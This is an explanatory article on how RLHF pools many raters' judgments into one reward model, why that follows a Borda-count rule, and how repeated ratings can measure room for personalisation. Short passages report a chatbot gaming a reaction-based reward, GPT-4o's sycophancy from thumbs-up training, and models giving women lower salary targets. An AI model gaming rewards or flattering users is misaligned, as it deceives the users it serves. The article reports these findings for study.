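# Personalised behaviour from RLHF models trained on pooled ratings, and how to measure it

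## How ratings from many people train one model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers first train the model to predict text, using a very large body of writing, until it can continue almost any passage plausibly. Such a model often rambles after a question instead of answering it, so developers train it further, in a phase called post-training. RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT's release and is now one of several post-training stages. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides post-training into instruction tuning, where the model imitates good example answers; preference tuning, which includes RLHF; and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Preference tuning mostly affects style and other qualities that have no single correct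 form, such as an answer's length or how much it hedges.

Raters disagree with one another about those qualities, and so do the users who later receive the answers. Whether one model trained on everyone's ratings can still suit its answers to a particular person depends on what training preserves about individuals. The easiest way to see this is to follow a single rating through the process.

### Comparing answers and pooling the results

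A rater reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one, sometimes noting how much better it is. Developers ask for comparisons because most people find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, about 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. The researchers then broke each ranking into pairs, so nine answers gave 36 comparisons.

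Those contractors mostly judged answers to other people's prompts. They followed instructions that OpenAI's researchers had written, and had to guess what each writer wanted from the prompt alone. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes this role as "extension", in which annotators extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. On that view it makes sense to treat disagreement between annotators as noise, but it makes less sense if the aim is to learn what different people like.

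Next the developers pool the ratings, which they do in one of three ways.

The first is a majority vote, in which several raters judge the same pair and the answer with more votes becomes the label. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes this as standard practice when a pair has several raters. The official labels in MultiPref, a public dataset of about 10,000 pairs with four ratings each, are majority votes.

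Another way is to average scores. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected ratings from more than 6,400 people. Three to five people scored each pair of answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), and the team kept the three scores that agreed most. If those three differed by more than two points, the team discarded the pair, reasoning that the task was "overly subjective" or that the annotators had missed something. Otherwise it averaged the three scores and rounded the result.

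The last way is to put every comparison into one training file, with no arithmetic and no record of who made it. This happens naturally when each pair has only one rater, as most pairs did in the InstructGPT project because of cost. *ResponseRank* (2025) draws one of MultiPref's four ratings at random for each pair to imitate typical RLHF data.

To see what each method keeps, suppose five people compare a blunt answer with a heavily qualified one. Three prefer the blunt answer by two points, and two prefer the qualified answer by two points. A majority vote records a win for the blunt answer. The HelpSteer3 procedure keeps the three matching scores, drops the two dissenting ones and records a clear two-point win. The nameless file keeps all five judgments, but pooling has removed the raters' identities. Nothing in the file connects the two dissenters with their choices on fifty other pairs,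 where they may have wanted qualifications every time.

The loss matters because raters often disagree. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, an earlier NVIDIA dataset. They read samples of these cases and attributed most of the disagreement to personal taste or unclear prompts, and only a minority to errors in the answers. Length was the most common cause.

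### Fitting the reward model

The comparisons cover only the answers that raters happened to read, and the next stage of training needs a score for any answer to any prompt. A reward model provides it. Developers usually build one from a language model by replacing its output layer with one that returns a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and an answer y. To fit it they use the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952 and turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers one answer to the other:

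P(y1 preferred to y2) = sigmoid(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2))

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the training file as probable as possible. Adding ten points to every score would change no prediction, because predictions depend only on the gaps between scores.

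The formula has a symbol for the prompt and one for each answer, and none for the rater. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, point out, it implicitly assumes that all annotators share the same underlying preferences. So it does not help if a dataset happens to keep its raters' identities, because a standard reward model has no input for them. The rater has become hidden context, meaning something that influenced the rating but that the reward model never receives. (When raters differ in such hidden ways, the fitted scores follow a voting rule called the Borda count.)

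*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) describes a population in which 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats. If their choices are pooled without recording who made them, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the data scores the direct answer about 0.41 higher, which is the natural logarithm of 60/40. The gap would be the same if every annotator were nearly indifferent and chose the direct answer 60% of the time, so the scores cannot show whether annotators disagree with one another or are each nearly indifferent.

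### Tuning the policy

The policy is the language model that writes the answers. In the final stage developers give it prompts, score its answers with the reward model, and adjust it so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Left unchecked, this process finds answers that score well without being good. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a Meta model to earn heart-shaped "Love" reactions, and under strong pressure it began closing conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with, and maximise

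average r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the policy, π_ref is its starting point, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities of the policy's answers have moved. The number β sets the price of moving. This problem has an exact solution, which real training only approximates:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

The tuned policy's probability for each answer is the starting model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one.

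In the 60/40 population, the tuned policy's behaviour depends heavily on β. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give the direct answer and the caveated one. With β at 1, the tuned policy gives the direct answer 60% of the time. With β at 0.1, it does so about 98% of the time, so a modest majority among the raters produces nearly uniform output. At either setting, the odds are the same for everyone who sends that prompt, so a user who wants caveats gets them only by chance, 40% of the time at the first setting and about 2% at the second.

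Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular alternative, skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the comparisons, but it still pools everyone's ratings. As Liu and colleagues show, DPO follows from the same objective and the same Bradley-Terry assumption, and it also trains on a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one, with nothing to identify the rater.

Both r(x, y) and π(y|x) depend on x, which is the only place where information about the user can appear. InstructGPT's developers had user IDs for the prompts they collected, but used them only to cap each user's contribution at 200 prompts and to keep any one user's prompts from appearing in both the training and the test data. Besides the question, x can include earlier turns of the conversation or a note that the person asking is a nurse, and a different x can lead to a different answer. Pooled ratings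 can help the model learn to adapt its answers to such information. If raters tend to prefer simpler explanations whenever a prompt mentions that the writer is a beginner, the reward model can learn that pattern without any record of who the raters were.

### What counts as personalisation

Personalisation means giving answers that change with the user and serve that user better than the answer everyone else would get. A system can change its answers from user to user without serving anyone better. A model that gives an expert a terse derivation and a newcomer a worked example is personalising only if each of them is better off for it.

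Salary advice is one case where models change their answers for different users without serving them better. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, sent four language models 80,000 requests for help with a job negotiation, from candidates who differed only in first names and pronouns. All four models recommended lower salary targets for the women, with gaps ranging from $1,594 (Llama 3.3 70B) to $15,915 (Claude Sonnet 4.6). The models also ranked remote work and parental leave higher for women, and stock options and relocation assistance higher for men, although no prompt mentioned a family or any preference. One could defend the advice on parental leave as a guess at what many women want, but it is hard to see how a lower salary target serves a woman with the same qualifications as the man. Born and colleagues measured only the advice, not its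 effect on real negotiations, and they caution against quoting a single average gap because the models differed tenfold.

The two conditions also require different evidence. A tester can check whether answers change by altering the user's details and comparing the outputs. Checking whether the change serves the user requires someone to judge the answers from that user's point of view. When the user is unavailable, testers use stand-ins such as invented personas or other models.

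Personalisation is one way to pursue pluralistic alignment, the goal of making AI systems serve people with differing values, not just the average or the majority.

### Where information about a user comes from

A developer can personalise answers using a description of the user, a raw record of the user's past conversations, or the user's own ratings. A description is text such as "I teach chemistry and prefer short answers", which the user may have typed or the system may have inferred. The description and the record can both go straight into x. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) lists profiles, dialogue histories and inferred preferences as the usual signals, and notes that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude now all have memory that persists across sessions. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026),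 no technique is best in all cases, because the choice depends partly on what data exists; looking things up in a user's history, for instance, works poorly for someone who has barely any.

A rating records which of two answers a person chose, whereas a description of the person leaves the model to infer what they would like. With enough ratings from one user, a developer could fit a reward model for that user or test whether a supposedly personalised answer pleased them. Developers usually lack these ratings.

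Users rarely rate responses. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from 372 developers who regularly used a coding assistant inside Google. The developers clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns (0.6%), or about one rating for every two developers. At Meta, Han and colleagues found that users gave a Love reaction to about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages.

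Developers tend to pool the few ratings that users give. Meta's team trained one reward model on the reactions of all users, with only the conversation and the answer as inputs. In April 2025, OpenAI similarly added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as a reward signal for an update to GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), that signal probably contributed to the model's sycophancy, and the company withdrew the update within days.

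Paid raters produce far more data, but much of it reaches other developers without each rater's separate ratings. HelpSteer2 at first contained only mean scores, and its creators added the individual ratings later, according to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025). In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) searched for datasets that keep each annotator's labels on pairs judged by several people, and found few. PRISM, a well-known dataset on differences between raters, assigns one participant to each conversation, so no two people judge the same answers.

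*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces an exception, the Community Alignment dataset. Its annotators were told to rely solely on their own opinion, and they made a median of 67 comparisons each. Researchers can group these comparisons by annotator and have enough data to study how people differ. But the dataset is intended to be anonymous, so a developer cannot match an annotator to a person who later uses the model.

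## What a reward model learns from pooled ratings

A reward model trained on pooled ratings gives each answer a single score, even when many raters disagree. The argument that this rules out personalisation starts with how training combines the conflicting ratings. Training follows a voting rule that nobody deliberately chose. Under this rule, the highest-scoring answer can be one that most people would not pick, and collecting more anonymous ratings does not help.

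The losses can also add up. Gârbacea points out that one user may be in the minority on formality, level of detail and style at once. If 60% of users share the majority taste on each trait, and the tastes are independent, about 22% share it on all three. An answer that follows the majority on every trait would then go against the taste of nearly four in five users on at least one.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

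*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gave the problem its standard form. It writes the value of an answer a as u(a, z), where z is the hidden context. This context can include the rater's identity, the instructions the rater was following, the day of the week and carelessness. The reward model gives each answer only one score, so training has to combine the values of u(a, z) across every z in the data.

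Bradley-Terry training on pooled ratings provably combines the raters' preferences by Borda count. An answer's Borda count is its average win rate, the chance that a random rater prefers it to a random alternative. Elections that use Borda count produce the same order by giving a candidate one point each time a voter ranks a rival below them. With unlimited comparisons and a reward model free to give each answer any score, one answer scores higher than another exactly when its Borda count is higher.

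The proof is short in the version that Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey. Fix a prompt, and let P(y, z) be the share of raters who prefer answer y to answer z. Training adjusts the score r(y) until no small change improves the fit. At that point

average over z of sigmoid(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y, z)

The right-hand side is y's actual average win rate, which is its Borda count. The left-hand side is the win rate that the reward model predicts, which rises with r(y). An answer with a higher Borda count must therefore have a higher score. This holds even if raters disagree and no single Bradley-Terry formula describes them all. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying identity to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments.

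Real reward models meet the theorem's conditions only roughly, because all their scores depend on the same parameters and raising one score shifts others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple linear reward model can rank two answers in the opposite order to a unanimous group of raters. The Borda result also fits best when the training data includes every individual comparison. If developers instead reduce each pair to a majority vote before training, the result is the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head majority votes they win.

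### Why small groups lose

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with an imaginary company whose chatbot advises high school students on college admissions. The company asks its customers which answers they find helpful. Some of the answers are about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather read about something else, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. Most students gain slightly, but low-income students lose information they need to work out how to pay for college.

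This happens because a comparison records which answer someone prefers, but not by how much. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives a numerical example. Nine in ten users value one answer at 0.5 and another at 1. The remaining tenth also value the first at 0.5, but find the second offensive and value it at −10. The first answer has the higher average value (0.5 against −0.1), but the second wins about 56% of comparisons, so the reward model learns to rank it higher. Changing −10 to −1,000 would make almost no difference, because the offended users already choose the first answer almost every time.

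Pooling ratings can override the preference of a majority as well as that of a minority. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) describes five people choosing a colour. Three rank blue first, then red, then green. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. Red wins with 7 Borda points to blue's 6 and green's 2, although three of the five people like blue best. Without green on the list, blue would have won. This happens because the Borda count favours answers that do tolerably well against many alternatives.

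Experiments also show that small groups' preferences lose out, although not all of them isolate the voting rule as the cause. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) proved a lower bound on the gap between a pooled policy and a group's own ideal policy. The bound grows as the group's share of the population shrinks and as its preferences become more distinctive. They also trained a small language model, GPT-2, on film-review data in which a majority wanted positive text and a minority wanted concise text. The trained model's text was very positive but not concise.

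A short, positive review would have pleased both groups, since the majority hardly cared about length and the minority hardly cared about tone. It would also have had the highest Borda count, so the voting rule alone does not explain the failure. Limited data or the optimisation itself may have contributed.

*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju et al., 2026) compares pooled training with a method that keeps preference groups separate while learning rewards. In a controlled, noise-free setting, keeping the groups separate raised overall accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9% and reduced the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

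### A worked example with three summary lengths

Shirali and colleagues also give an example with three equally common types of user, so no group is a minority. Type A loves long summaries, type B loves short ones, and type C mildly prefers medium ones.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward for type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
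| Average reward | 1.333 | 1 | 1.333 |
| Average win rate | 0.498 | 0.503 | 0.498 |

The win rates come from applying the Bradley-Terry formula to each type separately. When a medium summary meets a short one, types A and C each choose the medium one with probability sigmoid(1), or 0.731, and type B chooses it with probability sigmoid(−3), or 0.047. The average is 0.503. By symmetry, the medium summary has the same win rate against the long one. Short and long tie with each other at 0.5 and lose narrowly to medium, so each has an overall win rate of 0.498. Training therefore ranks the medium summary first, although it has the lowest average reward.

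In this example, the fitted reward model would score the medium summary only about 0.013 above the others, and the order would reverse if all three types valued it at 0.97 instead of 1. If the starting model writes each length equally often and β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from that model, is 1, the tuned policy would write medium summaries 33.6% of the time, up from 33.3%. The example shows that Borda count and average reward can disagree, but users would barely notice the difference here.

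Type A loses far more from sharing a policy with everyone else. A policy tuned for type A alone, again with β at 1, would write long summaries 94% of the time and give those users an average reward of 3.79, compared with 1.66 from the pooled policy. A policy tuned to the true average reward would give them only 1.74, because it would still divide its output between people who want opposite things. A better voting rule would therefore recover very little of what personalisation could offer them.

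### Why more anonymous ratings do not help

An answer's average win rate depends on which alternatives it is compared with. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, two equally common types of user judge three answers. One type values them at 6, 1 and 4, and the other at 3, 9 and 4. When the third answer makes up 2% of the answers sampled for comparison, and the other two share the rest equally, the trained reward model ranks the second answer above the first. At 4% the order flips, even though the users' values are the same. The first answer beats the third 57% of the time and the second beats it only 52% of the time, so sampling the third more often raises the first answer's average win rate relative to the second's.

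Language models make this more likely because they tend to produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues explain that a reward model can count each paraphrase as a separate opponent, so the scores depend partly on how many paraphrases of each answer the generator produced.

Shirali and colleagues used surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, to see how often sampling matters with real opinions. They estimated how much people of different political leanings valued each option, then varied how often each option appeared in comparisons. The Borda ranking changed for 306 of 1,519 questions (about 20%), and the top option changed for 136. This suggests that the problem is real but not universal, although survey options differ from chatbot answers and the researchers inferred the values from the share of people who chose each option.

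A deeper obstacle is that different populations can produce identical comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with an example of two answers. Everyone values the first at 0. In one population, half the people value the second at 3 and half at −1, for an average of 1. In another, half value it at 1 and half at −3, for an average of −1. If people always choose the answer they value more, both populations split evenly, so no method can always find the answer with the higher average value from the comparisons alone. Shirali and colleagues extend the result to raters who choose probabilistically, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

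*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes the pooled reward as the utility function of a "mythical" user, and calculates how far the average utility of real users can fall below the best that any single policy could achieve. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1, people choose an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 about 99% of the time, and each person supplies only one comparison. Then every training method has some worst-case population, chosen to make that method do badly, for which it achieves no more than about 40% of the best possible average.

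Ordinary pooled training did much better when Shirali and colleagues tested it with a Llama model and simulated users who preferred long, short or medium-length text. The resulting reward model agreed with the true average reward on 89.6% of test pairs.

Shirali and colleagues can estimate how widely users differ and partly correct DPO when they know which judgments came from the same person, even if they have only two from each person. If every type of user has judged every pair of responses, they can recover the policy that maximises average reward, using only the pairs on which all types agree.

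The summary example shows why this works. When a short summary is compared with a medium one, all three types choose the short one 6.9% of the time and the medium one 2.5% of the time. The ratio of these figures is 2.718, and its natural logarithm is 1. Dividing by the number of types gives 1/3, which is exactly the gap in average reward. The short summary therefore wins more of the unanimous cases, even though the medium one gets slightly more votes overall.

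Those unanimous cases make up only about 9% of the comparisons, and the method discards the rest. Shirali and colleagues studied whether direct losses, the kind that DPO uses, can avoid this waste. They call a loss consistent if training on enough data with it produces the best policy, and they proved that with more than three user types, any consistent direct loss must discard every comparison on which the types disagree. The proof covers losses that depend on the prompt and answers only through the probabilities that the tuned and starting models assign. A developer can avoid the waste by training a reward model for each type and averaging their scores, but this takes extra training and storage. It also requires knowing which ratings came from which type, and a developer who knows that could give each type its own policy instead.

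### Predicting a spread of scores

If one score hides disagreement, a reward model could predict a range of scores instead. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this distributional preference learning. In one version, the model gives each answer a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and training fits both to the comparisons using

P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which has an S shape much like the sigmoid's. A large σ marks an answer whose value depends heavily on hidden context. Another version divides the range of possible scores into ten levels and predicts a probability for each.

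The researchers tested both versions on a public Anthropic dataset in which some comparisons reward helpfulness and others reward avoiding harm. They hid which standard applied to each pair and measured the share of variation in scores that came from differences between the answers rather than from hidden context. For the first version, this share was 0.89 on helpfulness data alone and 0.77 on harmlessness data alone, but 0.53 on the mixture. The lower share on the mixture showed that the method had detected the conflicting standards without labels.

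The spread also helped against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture preferred the harmful answer to the safe one in 25% of test cases. Scoring each answer by the bottom of its predicted range, using the ten-level version, cut this to 13% but also lowered accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons from 68.2% to 66.2%.

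However, the spread of scores for each answer doesn't show whether the same users like both answers, which is essential for personalisation. In the summary example, a perfect distributional model would predict the same spread for short and long summaries, with a reward of 4 from a third of users and 0 from the rest. It would make the same predictions if one third of users loved both lengths and everyone else disliked both. Finding out which length a user likes is useful only in the first population. The formula above cannot distinguish the two cases because adding the variances treats the two answers' scores as independent, as if a different random person had judged each one.

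Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, describe the missing element as persistent annotator identity, meaning that the same person's tastes carry over from one judgment to the next. They note that this isn't needed to flag a risky chatbot answer, since the spread for that answer is enough. Their method searches for a set of complete reward functions, ideally including one for each group, without group labels. Even if it succeeds, the system must still work out which function suits a new user, for instance from a few of that user's choices.

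Anonymous data also limits how far anyone can trust the spread itself. Shirali and colleagues proved that standard estimation methods cannot reliably recover how much reward gaps vary between users from such data, so a fitted spread rests partly on the assumed shape of the curve. (What anonymous comparisons can reveal about the causes of disagreement is a separate question.)

### When the prompt reveals the user's type

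All these results apply within a single prompt, where the model has no information about the user's type. Shirali and colleagues say that a single policy for everyone is necessary when user types can't be observed at the time of use. The proof of the Borda theorem also treats each prompt separately, and the same pooled ratings can produce different rankings for different prompts.

Suppose the students in the college-admissions example mention their family's income when they ask a question, and then rate the answers. Income is no longer hidden context, because the prompt contains it, and most ratings on the low-income prompts now come from students who want to hear about the Pell Grant. The Borda count for those prompts puts the grant first, even though the company pools everyone's ratings and trains one reward model.

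While preparing their experiment, Siththaranjan and colleagues found that reward models trained on the original Anthropic dataset scored answers for helpfulness or harmlessness depending on the prompt, even though the data didn't label which standard applied. The models could do this because most prompts in the helpfulness half were innocent requests, while many in the harmlessness half were attempts to provoke harmful behaviour. To hide the standard, the researchers had to use GPT-3.5 to relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard.

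In that case the prompt revealed a rating standard, not a person's taste, and the ratings followed that standard. A sentence about the user will have the same effect only if ratings in the training data change with such sentences. They do in the admissions example, because the students rate answers to their own questions. Paid raters mostly judge answers to other people's prompts, so a reward model can learn from their ratings only what the raters think a low-income student would want to read.

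## Checking whether raters' disagreements leave room for personalisation

Personalisation can help only if people differ in ways that last. If a rater prefers a blunt answer today but would choose the heavily qualified one next week, a model that learns today's choice has learned nothing useful about that person. A developer can check for lasting differences before building anything, but anonymous votes alone are not enough. Some raters have to judge the same pair twice, and the check works better if they can also say they have no preference.

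### Why an even split is ambiguous

Suppose 1,000 anonymous raters compare a blunt answer with a qualified one, and half choose each. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that very different populations could produce this result. Everyone might be unsure, and equally likely to pick either answer on any given day. There might be two camps, one that always wants bluntness and one that always wants qualifications. Or nobody might have a preference, and people pick at random because they have to choose.

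How the developer should respond depends on which of these is true. If everyone is unsure, the developer can average out the disagreement as noise, which Saravanan and colleagues call denoising. If there are two camps, personalisation would help everyone. If people have no preference, perhaps because the prompt is too vague to judge the answers, it makes more sense to ask for more information.

The votes cannot show which response is right. Saravanan and colleagues proved that, for any two of these populations, every test based on anonymous votes is wrong at least half the time for one of them.

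### Asking the same person twice

Repeated questions reveal the two camps. In that population, two different raters disagree half the time, but nobody ever contradicts their own earlier choice. In the other two populations, raters contradict themselves as often as they contradict one another. Saravanan and colleagues turn this difference into a measure of persistent disagreement, the part that remains when each person answers again:

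persistent disagreement = 2 × (disagreement between different raters − disagreement of raters with themselves)

The result ranges from 0, when people differ only by chance, to 1, when half of them always choose one answer and half always choose the other. To derive it, we count one answer as +1 and the other as −1. If m is a person's average over many repeats and μ is the average of m over everyone, then two different raters disagree with probability (1 − μ²)/2, and one rater asked twice gives different answers with probability (1 − average of m²)/2. The first probability minus the second is half the variance of m, and this variance is the persistent disagreement.

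For example, suppose different raters disagree 45% of the time and individual raters contradict themselves 20% of the time. The gap is 25 percentage points, so persistent disagreement is 0.5. These figures could come from two camps, about 70% and 30% of raters, that favour opposite answers, with every rater choosing their favourite about 89% of the time. They could also come from a population in which 46% always choose one answer, 14% always choose the other and 40% choose at random.

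The formula assumes that a person's second answer doesn't depend on their first. Someone who remembers their earlier choice and repeats it will look more consistent than they are, which inflates the estimate. A habit of picking the response on the left also looks like a lasting preference, unless the developer reverses the order the second time.

### Letting raters say they have no preference

In the second population above, the 40% who choose at random might be torn between the answers or might not care. An "abstain" or "no preference" option lets them say so. Saravanan and colleagues combine the share of raters who use it with persistent disagreement in a simple rule:

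- If the share without a preference is above a chosen threshold, ask for more information.
- Otherwise, personalise if persistent disagreement is above its own threshold.
- If both are low, denoise.

Because the rule checks abstentions first, it can miss a need for personalisation. If the 40% all abstained, it would recommend asking for more information, even though the other 60% have firm and conflicting preferences.

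Saravanan and colleagues tested the rule only on synthetic data, with both thresholds at 0.15. They gave each simulated question 512 anonymous votes and added up to 64 repeated ratings and 64 ratings with an abstain option. With anonymous votes alone, the rule did little better than chance. Adding repeated ratings let it identify the questions that called for personalisation but not those that called for more information, while adding the abstain option did the reverse. The rule reliably identified all three kinds of question only when it had both. They generated the data from the same assumptions as their proofs, so the test confirms the mathematics but not that real raters behave this way.

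Checking questions one at a time could also be expensive. For gaps as large as those in the simulation, the paper's formula gives a worst case of about 9,000 repeated ratings to guarantee the right decision on a single question with 95% confidence. A developer who only wants to know whether personalisation is worth attempting doesn't need that many. Persistent disagreement depends on a simple difference between two rates, so the developer can average both rates over many pairs, each with only a few repeats.

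A high average would show that people differ, but not what kinds of people there are or what each kind wants. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) found in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that choices between two answers are not enough to recover the different types of preference in a population, but rankings of three answers can be enough.

### How consistent real raters are

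In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should check whether ratings reflect real preferences before deciding how to combine or personalise them. They draw on decades of survey research, including Philip Converse's 1964 finding that people asked the same political questions at different times often gave almost unrelated answers.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in PRISM, where some participants rated the same answer to the same prompt more than once. One participant gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. The researchers examined 44 repeats with a gap of at least 15 points, and judged that the content gave no plausible basis for a preference in 25 of them. They chose these repeats for their inconsistency, so the sample can't be used to estimate how often people contradict themselves.

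The other dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), which asked 100 people to rate the same 150 prompts for harmfulness, from 0 to 100. Nobody rated a prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared each person's scores for prompts that made the same request in different words. In 16.7% of these comparisons, the two scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version.

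Neither dataset is enough to calculate persistent disagreement. PRISM contains repeats, but no two participants judge the same answers. In PluriHarms, everyone judges the same prompts, but there are no exact repeats.

Ghafouri and colleagues also studied how inconsistent raters affect safety labels. For each PluriHarms rater, they measured how much the scores varied among prompts on the same theme, such as self-harm, compared with random sets of prompts scored by the same person. On average, the more consistent half of the raters scored the prompts 13.2 points more harmful than the other half did. To imitate a small annotation project, they repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether its score was above 50. They report that removing the less consistent raters flips the majority label for 18.6% of prompts.

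These figures probably overstate the effect of filtering. The paper's summary describes the 13.2 points as a shift caused by filtering, but they are the difference between the two halves, so removing one half would move the overall average by only about half as much. According to an appendix, 17 labels changed when only the more consistent raters voted, and 11 changed when only the less consistent ones did. The 17 changes are about 11% of the 150 labels, and the reported 18.6% is close to the percentage for both sets of changes combined.

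The measure of inconsistency is also questionable, because it compares scores for different prompts. Li and colleagues designed their prompts to range from benign to clearly harmful, so a careful rater should score prompts on the same theme differently. Some raters classed as inconsistent may have drawn finer distinctions between prompts.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) includes a more direct test. Annotators rated how similar two texts were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a delay and in reverse order. Each repeat rating was within one point of the original. Yet different annotators agreed only weakly about similarity of meaning, with a score of 0.33 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Lasting differences between people would produce this pattern, although the annotators were judging similarity, not which text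 they liked.

Lasting disagreements between raters may not reflect different tastes. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, separates systematic from random variation because a model can learn only from systematic variation. But a rater can also misread the instructions systematically. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one person may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Each could rate consistently in every repeat test, and clearer instructions might still remove their disagreement. Misreading and taste can be hard to separate, since someone who reads "helpful" as "supportive" may also want supportive answers.

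### Measuring the room for personalisation

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much personalisation could achieve by comparing the consistency of users' own choices with a non-personalised reward model's accuracy, the share of a user's choices it predicts correctly. The paper defines the room for personalisation as the gap between the two.

In the example with 45% and 20% disagreement, about 66% of all choices favour the more popular answer, so the best non-personalised model is right 66% of the time. Raters agree with themselves 80% of the time, which leaves 14 percentage points of room for personalisation. This estimate is cautious, because a perfect model of each person could be right more than 80% of the time. If everyone chose their favourite 89% of the time, they would agree with themselves about 80% of the time, but the model would be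 right 89% of the time by always predicting the favourite.

Dong and colleagues compared three datasets. P-SOUPS simulates users with opposing preferences for expertise, informativeness and style. Personal-LLM uses existing reward models in place of users. Only TL;DR, a set of summaries of Reddit posts, has human raters, and the researchers kept the five who had rated the most.

| | P-SOUPS | TL;DR | Personal-LLM |
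|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| Pairs on which any user disagrees | 100% | 49% | 87% |
| Pairs on which at least 30% oppose the majority | 98% | 27% | 16% |
| How often the majority vote matches a user's choice | 51–59% | 81–87% | 33–93% |
| Users' consistency | 100% | Unknown | 100% |

The simulated users are perfectly consistent by construction. Dong and colleagues had no repeated ratings for TL;DR, the only dataset with real people, so they could not measure the room for personalisation there. They suggest that human consistency probably doesn't exceed 90%.

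They then tested how well eight methods, two of which ignore who the user is, predict users' choices. All but one of the trained reward models started from Llama 2 7B, a small Meta model released in 2023. The table gives each method's accuracy with the most training data.

| Method | How it works | P-SOUPS | TL;DR | Personal-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model | No further training | 51% | 65% | 62% |
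| Pooled reward model | Trains on everyone's ratings together | 49% | 64% | 74% |
| Retrieval | Shows a language model three of the user's past choices | 48% | 49% | 51% |
| Conditional reward model | Adds a user ID to the prompt | 50% | 61% | 72% |
| Individual reward models | Trains a separate model for each user | 80% | 62% | 86% |
| Variational preference learning | Infers a hidden summary of the user's tastes from their ratings | 62% | 64% | 74% |
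| Group preference optimisation | Learns across users how to predict from a few examples | 51% | 59% | 81% |
| Personalised reward model | Learns shared tastes and a representation of each user together | 86% | 68% | 88% |

The gains from personalisation depended heavily on how much users disagreed. The best method beat the pooled model by 37 percentage points on P-SOUPS, 14 on Personal-LLM and 4 on TL;DR. With only 1,000 training examples, separate models for the TL;DR raters did worse than the pooled model (56% against 59%). The conditional model did no better than guessing on P-SOUPS, even though it was given the user's identity.

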